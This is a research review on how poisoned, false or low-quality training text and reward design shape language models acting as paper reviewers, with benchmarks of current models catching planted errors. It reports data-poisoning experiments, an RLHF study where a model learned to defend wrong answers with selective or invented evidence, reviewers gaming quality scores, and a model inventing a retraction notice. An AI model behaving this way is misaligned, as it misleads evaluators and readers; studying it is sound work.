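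The same team built a checker that compares a model's statements with a network of established medical relations. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content. A critique of a new paper is harder to check this way, because no database records whether that paper reports participants who dropped out.

### From a false fact to a wrong decision

A critic has to use facts to reach a judgement, not just recall them. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a falsehood that a model has learned also affects decisions that depend on it. They took eight pretrained models and trained two matched versions of each a little further. For each target country, one version's training text included 1,000 statements of the true capital, while the other's included 1,000 statements of a false one, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The rest of the text, its order and the training schedule were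 the same.

The models then took part in a game. A board shows eight cities, which the model can't see. The model answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. Training included no text about the game. Here are the results for five of the eight models, as percentages:

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly, after false text | Game picks the false capital, after true text | Game picks the false capital, after false text | Game picks the true capital, after true text | Game picks the true capital, after false text |
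|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

All the models learned the false capitals almost perfectly, yet false training raised the share of games that ended in the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. This is partly because the rule allows one wrong answer. But a different form of question was also enough to weaken the learned falsehood. Even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false capital's side in only 42.4 per cent of cases, compared with 27 to 29 per cent after true training.

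The false text also caused errors that don't show up as the false answer. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy but picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can end up choosing a third city. A similar mixture could lead a model to write an objection that looks unrelated to any falsehood in its training text.

Asking the model about the fact doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. In a test with 500 statements per country, false training switched the smallest model from the correct choice to the false capital in 63 games. In 26 of those games, the model still preferred the true capital when asked directly.

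Benchmarks are just as uninformative here. After training on false statements about capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU than before, but training on true ones lowered its score almost as much. The 0.31-point difference between the two could be chance. Without the matched model trained on true statements, Tian and Rizoiu might have blamed the false statements for a loss that any further training would have caused.

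They then tried to repair the models by training them on the true capitals. When the false statements had replaced the true ones, the repaired models ranked the true capital higher in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons, but picked it in only 10.8 per cent of games, slightly below the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Models without the false training scored 88.4 per cent after the same repair. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy after the repair was 82.7 per cent, sometimes above and sometimes below that of the matched models. Scientific text mostly resembles this second case, since a false result usually appears in a literature that also contains sound ones. The evidence for the first case comes from three runs of a single small model.

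### A story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu repeated the experiment with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected posts or on neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

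Training on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 false answers included the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8.

To find out which part of the posts caused this, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3 per cent of answers when the number was the correct 24, and in 66.7 per cent when it was 183. Passages with the wrong number but the correct legal wording led to no such claims. The model could therefore learn the false claim of arrests without the false number.

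Scientific errors can work the same way. A model trained on text about the fabricated reading app may not retain the claimed gain of 10 points, but may retain the idea that such apps are known to work. It may then object, specifically, confidently and wrongly, that a sound study failed to find the effect. Nobody has tested this with scientific papers, and these experiments used high concentrations of false text. The Facebook posts were introduced after pretraining and made up 1.76 per cent of the training tokens, almost 2,000 times the share of false text in the medical study. The experiment shows what a model can learn from concentrated falsehoods, but gives little evidence about the effect of errors scattered through trillions of tokens.

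### How junk crowds out facts

Bad text can also harm a model without teaching it anything false. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people with random birth dates, universities and employers, and trained models on their biographies. Because the details were random, a model could get them right only by storing them. They counted the loss only on the words that carried a fact, since a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from" contains no information about a particular person.

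Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. A biography contains about 47.6 bits apart from the name, so at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of roughly 4 million people.

Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the biographies with junk that made up seven of every eight training tokens. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, the capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20. Even when each fact appeared 1,000 times, capacity was 1.3 times lower than with 100 appearances and no junk.

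This seems to conflict with the finding that large models can tolerate eight parts of shuffled text to one part of ordinary text. Mohri and colleagues consider the two results compatible, because a model needs enough capacity to absorb the junk. The results also use different measures. Average loss on web text depends heavily on common patterns, while the biographies test facts that appeared relatively few times in training. Objecting that another group tried the same method years ago requires one of these rarer facts. Junk could therefore make critiques more generic by reducing the model's knowledge of the field, although it wouldn't stop the model from reading a table in the paper under review.

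Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures of web text and invented biographies, and found that learning could jump abruptly as the share of biographies or the size of the model increased. If scientific facts behave like this, a slightly stricter filter might have almost no effect on one model and a large effect on another.

### Labels in place of filters

Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 without removing any text. They put the same special token in front of every useful passage, but didn't tell the model that the token indicated useful text.

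Gao, Wettig and colleagues tried this with ordinary web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). For the first 90 per cent of training, each document began with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org, which the model saw but didn't have to predict. For the last 10 per cent, the documents had no labels, so that the model would also work without them.

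With 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens, the labelled model averaged 56.7 per cent on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. Labels also helped models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and with three different web corpora. Gao and colleagues then varied the label:

| Label during the first 90% of training | Average score |
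|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Ending of the web address only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Topic written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Name of the website | 56.7 |
| Random string for each website | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |

Random strings worked as well as real names, so the model only had to learn from the labels which documents belonged together. The last phase of training, without labels, mattered much more than the choice of label. A model that saw labels throughout training scored only 50.3 when tested without them. Gao and colleagues ran each version once. They report that repeated runs vary little, but differences of a tenth of a point are still too small to interpret.

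A user can also put a label, such as a web address, in the prompt. On a test of common sense, the labelled model scored 60.9 per cent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 with no address, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, the labelled model scored 38.5 and the unlabelled model 35.2. But an unlabelled model reached 37.8 with either more text or stricter selection, so labels have no clear advantage over those methods in improving truthfulness.

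The grouping result limits how much website names can help with bad scientific text. A journal's website may contain both sound and retracted papers, and a conference's website both careful and careless reviews, so labelling text by website would group the good with the bad. Labels would have to record something more specific, such as a retraction or an editor's rating of a review. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work by Korbak and colleagues that labelled pretraining text with scores from a model of human preferences, which let users ask for text that people would prefer. The same approach could work for reviews if the scores reflected whether each objection was true, but if reviews scored higher for polished writing, the model would learn to associate polish with quality.

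### Which defects do harm

The evidence of harm is strongest for errors that look like expert writing. In the medical study, they did detectable harm when they made up one part in 100,000 of the training data. In the tests with false capitals, they affected all eight models, the largest of which had 48 billion parameters. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Training on false text raised the share of false choices by 4.0 percentage points in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 10.3 points in Gemma-2-9B.

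Recognisable junk harms small models and reduces how many rarely seen facts a model can store. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a model with 330 million parameters was already large enough to benefit from most amounts of shuffled text. Shuffled text is therefore unlikely to cause ungrounded critique in much larger models, although those models also have far more facts to store.

Machine-written text did little harm in the one relevant test. Allen-Zhu and Li had LLaMA 2 write 40 versions of each fictional biography, and models trained on these stored almost as much information per parameter as models trained on sentences from templates. LLaMA 2 sometimes made up extra details, but the facts being tested stayed the same across versions. This result doesn't apply to machine-written reviews if their objections are empty.

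The defects most likely to teach a model to criticise without checking are careless reviews and text separated from the material it refers to, and none of these experiments used either. The models also answered from memory and were never asked to judge a paper supplied in the prompt, so we can't tell whether they would have relied on a learned falsehood if the paper had contradicted it.

The matched design of Tian and Rizoiu could fill this gap. Researchers could train one copy of a model on papers followed by their own reviews, and another on the same papers and reviews, with the reviews swapped among papers in the same field. Both copies would train on the same sentences, so if the second wrote equally fluent but less grounded critiques, the cause would be the mismatch between reviews and papers.

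## Fine-tuning experiments on reviews and critiques

Reviewing models are fine-tuned on papers followed by their reviews, so if careless reviews teach a model to criticise carelessly, the effect should be easiest to see in these models. Several groups have trained them, and some have varied the reviews or the rewards. But none seems to have deliberately paired papers with the wrong reviews, or checked whether the models' objections were true, so most of the results concern tone, ratings and variety.

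### What a model learns from human reviews

Idahl and Ahmadi (2024), in *OpenReviewer*, collected 141,000 reviews of 36,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS since 2022. They removed the longest and shortest papers and reviews, and kept only reviews whose writers said they were fairly confident, which left about 79,000 reviews. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on these reviews and tested it on 400 other papers.

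| Reviewer | Average rating (1 to 10) | Rating matches at least one human reviewer's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before this training | 8.1 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 23.8 |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 55.5 |
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | – |

Training made OpenReviewer as harsh as human reviewers, but a harsh rating can accompany sound or unsound objections. Idahl and Ahmadi also asked GPT-4o whether its own review or OpenReviewer's was closer to the human ones, and it chose OpenReviewer's for 60 per cent of papers. They acknowledge that similarity to human reviews doesn't always mean quality.

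Idahl and Ahmadi report no model trained on all 141,000 reviews, so we can't tell what effect the filter had. Wu and colleagues attribute OpenReviewer's performance to a selection of reviews with diverse patterns of criticism, but Idahl and Ahmadi describe selecting only by length and reviewer confidence. Choosing confident reviewers may remove some guesswork, but it could also favour the tone that makes ungrounded critique persuasive. Idahl and Ahmadi tried to pair each review with the earliest version of the paper, because later versions often fix what the reviewer complained about. They also removed all appendices, so a review could object to a proof that was missing from the training text.

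Even good human reviews contain few references to specific places in a paper, so a model that imitates them closely will seldom cite a numbered table. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* counted phrases such as "Table 3" in reviews of ICLR papers. Human reviews averaged 1.3 references to numbered figures, tables, sections and equations, while reviews by a GPT model averaged 113 and those by a Llama model 0.4. The count misses abbreviations such as "Fig. 3" and results described in words, and it doesn't show whether the GPT model's references were right.

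Models can sound like reviewers without being fine-tuned on reviews. In *ReviewGrounder* (2026), general-purpose models such as GPT-4.1 scored close to the maximum for constructive tone and clarity, but consistently scored lower on evidence-based criticism. Fine-tuned reviewing models made moderate gains on evidence but still fell well short of the researchers' own system, which adds further steps and outside tools. This suggests that fine-tuning on reviews can improve grounding somewhat, though the models compared differ in more than their training reviews.

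### Training on generated reviews

Ho and colleagues varied the source of the training reviews and kept the other training conditions the same. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, then used the resulting model to generate reviews of ICLR 2024 submissions. They further trained four copies of this model on mixes of official and generated reviews of the 2024 papers, with 0, 33, 66 or 100 per cent generated. Each copy then reviewed the same 2,000 held-out papers three times. The percentages count only the reviews that the researchers generated, and the official reviews may also include some machine-written text.

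Before training, the researchers removed reviews that were very short, repetitive or missing parts of the conference form. A careless review with the right headings would pass these checks. The experiment therefore tests the effect of training on machine-written reviews, but it does not show how many of the objections in those reviews were false.

| Measure | 0% generated | 33% generated | 100% generated |
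|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews giving a rating of 3 | 20.1% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Reviews giving a rating of 6 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Rating entropy | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Distance between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.142 |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.579 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model uses the rating scale:

> H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of reviews with a given rating, and the sum covers all ratings. A value of 2.31 corresponds to about five equally common ratings, and 2.18 to about four and a half. To measure distance and spread, the researchers converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Lower distance or spread means the reviews are more similar.

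Reviews of the same paper grew steadily more alike as the share of generated reviews rose. Ratings, however, were most concentrated when that share was 33 per cent. The share of ratings that matched at least one official reviewer's fell from 74.55 per cent with no generated reviews to 72.53 per cent with only generated ones. This test is lenient, because a paper with official ratings of 3, 5, 6 and 8 offers four ways to match. The average distance from the official ratings barely changed, from 1.146 to 1.152 points.

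The change was clearer for weak papers. When an official reviewer had given a paper a 3, the model trained only on official reviews gave it a 5 or 6 in 54.7 per cent of cases, and the model trained only on generated reviews did so in 68.5 per cent. A reviewer that gives weak papers middling ratings may be overlooking their faults, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether its written objections were false or trivial.

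None of these measures tests grounding. Three reviews may be similar because they identify the same real error, or may raise different objections that are all wrong. Ho and colleagues make this point, and add that their distances may partly reflect style. The spread across papers is closest to a swap test, because stock complaints make reviews of different papers more alike. But that measure covers the whole review, including the summary of the paper, so a 5 per cent fall is weak evidence about the objections. The researchers give only one example of a more generic critique, the review that called results "not convincing enough".

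They sampled reviews at a temperature of 0.6, which makes a model favour its most likely words. If they used this setting for the training reviews as well as the test reviews, some of the loss of variety may also come from the sampling.

The loss was also small compared with the effect of training on reviews in the first place. On the same papers, the average distance was 0.075 for the original Llama model's reviews and 0.048 for those of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer and larger model. It was 0.142 even for the copy whose last training stage used only generated reviews, though that copy had learned from official reviews earlier. Repetitive reviews from a general-purpose model therefore can't be taken as a sign that it learned from generated reviews.

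Ho and colleagues then added another round of training to see whether the effect persists, comparing successors of the 0 per cent model with successors of the 33 per cent model. After a round with official reviews only, the two groups wrote about equally varied reviews of the same paper. When the new round included generated reviews, the successors of the 33 per cent model wrote more uniform reviews, with distances 3.0 to 7.9 per cent lower. Each model had generated the reviews for its own successors, so this difference could come from its earlier training or from more uniform reviews in the new round. The result with official reviews suggests that better data can undo much of the effect, at least after one exposure.

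The researchers also tried to correct the model without retraining it. They measured the average difference between its internal states when it processed official and generated reviews of the same papers, then added a fraction of that difference to its internal states as it wrote. The share of matching ratings rose from 72.53 to 73.42 per cent, but reviews of the same paper became even less varied, with the distance between them falling to 0.132. Agreement with reviewers and variety can therefore move in opposite directions, so an improvement in one is weak evidence of better critique.

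### Selecting the better reviews

A more direct test of filtering would be to train one model on all available reviews and another on only the best ones. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) came close to this in *REMOR*. They started with 16,800 reviews of 5,500 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2020 and used an automatic classifier to label the sentences in each review by eight kinds of content, including criticism, praise, examples, methods, results and suggestions. They scored each review by adding up the shares of its sentences that fell under each label, plus a measure of how much its wording overlapped with the paper's. They kept the top tenth, about 1,700 reviews, inserted reasoning written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet before each one, and used the result to train a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters.

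They also released a model trained on about 16,000 reviews, but give no results for it. They say only that preliminary results favoured training on high-quality samples. Their figures compare the model before and after fine-tuning on the selected reviews, and then after two kinds of reinforcement learning:

| Reviewer | Criticism (% of sentences) | Praise (%) | Suggestions (%) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
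| Human reviewers | 21.2 | 12.9 | 17.5 | 1.654 |
| Model before fine-tuning | 2.6 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 1.317 |
| After fine-tuning on the top tenth | 23.1 | 26.3 | 23.3 | 2.349 |
| After a reward with equal weights | 31.0 | 60.5 | 54.8 | 3.884 |
| After a reward with weights from human votes | 16.9 | 33.3 | 37.8 | 2.614 |

Fine-tuning raised the share of critical sentences from 2.6 per cent to slightly above the human level. Training on all the reviews, or on a random tenth of them, might have had a similar effect. The same score was used to select the training reviews and to grade the model, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The results come from 5,500 papers, apparently the ones in the training collection. On papers from two other conferences, fine-tuning raised the total score by 0.34, compared with 1.03 on the first set. In both tests, the model's wording overlapped slightly less with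 the paper's after fine-tuning.

*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* also sorts reviews by quality, but uses them to change the prompt instead of the model. The researchers scored ICLR 2024 reviews on length, submission date, citations and consistency, and sorted them into good, middle and bad groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned 30 reviews from each group into a checklist. Other models rated papers using a checklist, a conference's official guidelines, or neither. The table shows how far their ratings typically were from the average human rating.

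| Model | No guidelines | Checklist from good reviews | Checklist from bad reviews | Official NeurIPS guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 3.22 | 3.14 | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 3.13 | 3.06 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.69 | 2.51 |

The good reviews produced the better checklist for only one of the three models, and the official guidelines beat both checklists every time. This is weak evidence against selecting reviews by quality, because the sorting relied on outward signs of effort, and a checklist keeps the subjects of reviewers' complaints but not the papers they were reviewing. "Check for missing ablations" could come as easily from a careless reviewer who didn't look as from a careful one who found that an ablation was missing.

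In another prompting experiment, *PeerCheck* (2026) compared prompts that gave the model a structure for evaluating the paper with prompts that only asked for a human-like style. The structured prompts consistently produced more specific reviews with more practical suggestions. If the same holds for training, selecting reviews for their reasoning should help more than selecting them for their style.

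### Correct text that a model cannot verify

Selecting true objections might not be enough either. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), the most accurate training text did not produce the most accurate model. The researchers fine-tuned three models to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, training some versions on Wikipedia text and others on text the models had written themselves.

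The researchers split the text into individual claims and filtered them in two ways. An external filter kept a claim if the Wikipedia page supported it. An internal filter used a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state and predicts whether the claim is true, which gives a rough measure of what the model itself treats as true. The researchers kept the number of claims per training text the same under each method. If no claims survived the filter, they replaced the text with a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the person. Here are the results for biographies by Mistral 7B:

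| Fine-tuning text | Claims that Wikipedia supports (%) | Claims per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 10.1 | 26.9 |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9 | 10.6 | 32.2 |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5 | 11.2 | 27.6 |
| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6 | 10.5 | 29.3 |

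Training on Wikipedia gave hardly better results than training on a random selection of claims the model had generated, many of which must have been false. Text kept by the internal filter gave the best result, even though it was less accurate than text kept by the external filter. The researchers think this is because Wikipedia contains many facts the model had not already learned. A model trained to state such facts may also learn to make confident claims about people it has little information about.

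Training raised precision but lowered recall, in the terms used for critiques. The untrained model made roughly 19 supported claims per answer (29.6 per cent of 63.1 claims), while the most accurate model made about 8 and refused to answer more often.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found a similar effect earlier with short factual questions. The researchers varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned the examples with new facts more slowly than those that fitted what it already knew, but as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion. The length of training may therefore matter as well as the choice of text. OpenReviewer and the models trained on generated reviews were all trained on their text three times, which may have been enough to learn some unfamiliar material.

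Reviews contain a lot of this material. An expert who objects that another group tried the same method years ago may be right, but a model that has never encountered the earlier work can learn only that reviewers say such things. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar examples in their training text. A reviewing model might respond to a paper it can't follow with the kind of complaint that accompanied such papers in training. Nobody appears to have tested this with reviews, but if it happens, a model could still write ungrounded critique even after a filter had removed every false statement from its training text.

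Models pick up the style of such text quickly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a model used an authoritative tone in 57 per cent of its answers before training. After training on 20 million tokens, mostly of ChatGPT's answers, the share rose to 99 per cent, and more training barely changed it. On a test of factual questions, the same kind of training reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 10. Crowd workers nevertheless rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

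Narrow training on 6,000 examples that resembled the test questions worked better, raising the score from 17 to 22. Reviewing is also narrow in the sense that every review follows much the same form. But each paper requires different knowledge and checks, so training on a sound review of one paper may help little with reviewing the next. Starting with a larger model improved factual scores more reliably than additional imitation training did, which supports the explanation based on ability.

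### What rewards change

Taechoyotin and Acuna's reinforcement learning experiment shows that a reward can strongly shape critique. The model wrote four reviews of a paper at a time, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. With all measures weighted equally, training raised the total score from 2.349 to 3.884, and from 1.953 to 3.292 on papers from other conferences. In both tests, rewards changed this score more than fine-tuning did.

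The score is a poor guide to grounding, as the two remarks on the imaginary reading-app paper show. The stock complaint that begins "Although the results are promising" scores 4 if its single sentence is labelled as containing praise, results, criticism and a comment on methods. The grounded remark has one critical sentence and one about results, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5, or 1. The actual classifier may label them differently, but it cannot check whether an objection is true. The trained model's sentences average almost four labels each, and 60.5 per cent contain praise.

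In one example, which the researchers chose for its high score, the model complained that a section was hard to parse and that the experiments could be better organised, remarks that would fit many papers. A human review of the same paper, chosen for its low score, explained step by step how the method updates a matrix.

Taechoyotin and Acuna also derived reward weights from an earlier contest in which people chose between pairs of reviews. The best-fitting version, based on about 130 comparisons, gave 8.67 of 9 points to overlap with the paper's wording and 0.01 to criticism. The model trained on this reward wrote long, redundant reviews that were hard to understand. Overlap may indicate that a review is about its paper, but a model can also raise it by repeating what the paper says. The researchers had not carried out a blinded evaluation by experts, but they call for one.

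*REM-CTX* (2026), a successor to this system, also rewards agreement with outside information, such as assessments of a paper's novelty. Its reviews scored highest on overall coverage of the required aspects, but the researchers warn that its critiques may conflict with the assessments it received. An untrained model agreed more closely with the novelty assessments by writing mostly summaries with general strengths and weaknesses. Here too, a reward meant to tie reviews to evidence can favour text that contains little criticism.

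*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* comes closer to isolating the effect of rewards, because the researchers compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The reward came from a second model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. Human evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer.

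After the model was trained, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 70.2 per cent of the time, up from 46.7. The increase was about the same when the reward came from people who had judged this task without a time limit. Evaluators reported that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

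An invented quotation from a passage is much like an invented result in a paper. The model had already been through its earlier training, so the change came from the reinforcement learning. This supports the view that rewards can make a model's arguments less faithful to a text even if the pretraining data is filtered the same way. The study used a 7-billion-parameter model and hurried evaluators, so it doesn't show how often this happens in current systems that write reviews.

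Some newer reviewing systems use a reward that better reflects whether a comment is correct. Wu and colleagues describe *RbtAct*, which learns from authors' replies to reviewers, and *GoodPoint*, which uses authors' responses to identify comments that are both valid and actionable. Authors can easily tell when a reviewer has overlooked a number in the methods section, but they also have reasons to reject a sound criticism or to accept a mistaken one to please the reviewer.

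Planting errors in papers would provide a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers could change the gain for the weakest third of pupils so that it contradicts another table, then give the model both the original and the altered paper. The model would earn a point for identifying the contradiction in the altered paper and lose one for alleging it in the original. A model that makes the complaint equally often in both papers would average zero, however expert it sounds. One that finds the contradiction 80 per cent of the time and wrongly alleges it 10 per cent of the time would average 0.7 points per pair.

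The reward-trained reviewers that Wu and colleagues describe learn instead from composite quality scores, ratings, rubrics or authors' replies. A model trained on planted errors could become good at spotting altered numbers and still miss a badly chosen comparison group. But planted errors would let researchers train two models on the same reviews, reward one for finding real errors and the other for pleasing readers, and measure how much of the difference in grounding comes from the reward.

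## How current models perform as critics

Researchers have so far used planted errors mainly to test finished models. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 to rewrite passages in papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, so that each rewrite invalidated one of the paper's main claims. This produced 713 paper-error pairs. Five models then listed the passages most likely to contain the error. When allowed ten passages, GPT 5 included the right one in 39.1 per cent of cases, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 in 35.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21.5 per cent. Although Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted 448 of the errors, it came last, with 19.8 per cent.

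### What the models of 2026 catch

Newer models score higher on newer tests, but the tests use different errors, so the scores aren't directly comparable. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. A comment counted as a detection only if it quoted the altered passage and a separate model judged that it explained the planted error. On 24 papers, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8 per cent of the errors when it reviewed each paper in one go, and 71.6 per cent when it used OpenAIReview, a program that takes a model through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. OpenAIReview also raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 54.3 to 68.1 per cent and that of the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 14.7 to 33.0 per cent.

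With OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 caught 85.2 per cent of flaws in experiments and their analysis, but only 47.3 per cent of small changes to equations and numbers. Some of the planted errors it missed may not have been real errors. When the researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

In the most detailed test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Each model received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the percentage of errors caught, give or take roughly 5 to 9 points.

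| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

The tools in the third row come from Claude Code, a program that lets the model run calculations and fetch papers. They did not help with the short prompt. In the astrophysics runs, the model only read the paper and replied. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' mathematics and numbers, but it never fetched a cited paper to check whether the citation was accurate.

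Zubeldia and colleagues also built their own system, Skepthical, which is required to perform such checks. It caught 70.6 per cent of errors in astrophysics and 76.7 per cent in machine learning. With a shorter version of the long prompt, GPT-5.5 alone caught 68.9 and 76.1 per cent, and the differences could be due to chance.

Missing information is harder for models to detect than wrong information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning then caught 71, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Litvak deleted one paper's statements about preregistration (publicly committing to a study plan in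 advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission.

Models ask for missing material, often too readily, as Du and colleagues found with older models. A model can apparently request many extra experiments and still not notice that a particular paper lacks something it needs.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Litvak ran in June 2026, are the newest models in any of these tests. Nobody appears to have published comparable results for models released since then.

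### False alarms

GPT-5.5 caught all 71 of Litvak's errors but made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Without extended reasoning, it caught 66 and made 704 comments. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were right, so the results show recall but not precision. Nguyen and colleagues also measured only recall on their planted errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues did measure false alarms, by having every system review an unaltered copy of each paper. A model picked out the clear-cut objections in each review, and other models and programs checked them. For most general-purpose systems, fewer than 10 per cent of these objections were clearly false. The exceptions were the three models in the table, which had rates of 11.5 to 22.7 per cent when they reviewed machine-learning papers using the long prompt without tools. Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger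 systems, 30 per cent of those in astrophysics and 67 per cent of those in machine learning were false, compared with 3 per cent of general objections.

These rates are weak evidence about stock complaints, because the first model sends the checkers only clear-cut objections. A remark that "the evaluation is not sufficiently robust" is open to interpretation, so it would probably never reach the checkers. The rates also exclude objections that the checkers found ambiguous. A review could therefore consist mostly of ungrounded remarks and still have a low false-alarm rate.

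Openly available models raised far more doubtful objections when tested. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight journals. Thelwall asked whether each article contained "clear errors" in its methods and told the models not to mention anything they were unsure about. Among the articles for which each model gave a usable answer, Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in 97 to 100 per cent, depending on the journal, GPT OSS 120B in 58 to 95 per cent, and DeepSeek R1 70B in 58 to 86 per cent.

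Thelwall checked some of these claims by hand. Some were wrong, and others correctly identified minor errors, such as a missing decimal point. In 30 articles, only two claims of error looked plausible, and both were too complex to settle. The claims also varied much more between models than between journals, so they seem to depend more on the model than on the text it was given.

### Retracted articles

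The main part of Thelwall's study tested the same three models on facts about the literature. Without internet access, the models received the titles and abstracts of 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023, chosen because they had attracted a lot of attention on social media. GPT OSS labelled 82 per cent of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 labelled 84 per cent that way, and DeepSeek R1 88 per cent.

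The models retained something from training. All three correctly identified the same 14 articles, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have agreed on less than one. But the detailed reasons they gave for retractions were usually wrong. For example, Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity partly to fabricated data, but the official notice said the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

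The models rarely claimed falsely that an article had been retracted. Across 34,070 unretracted articles, they made this error 55 times when given the full text and 28 times when given the title and abstract. Nearly half of the responses to the full texts were missing or in the wrong format, but the error rate among the usable ones was 0.11 per cent.

For some of the 55 false claims, the model also invented a complete retraction notice. In one, it accused a sound mathematics article of copying text, equations and figures from three earlier papers, which it cited, and claimed that an independent review had found mathematical inconsistencies. The notice had the vocabulary, form and confident tone of an expert finding, but only the article's title was real. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking the model to copy out the retraction notice "if relevant".

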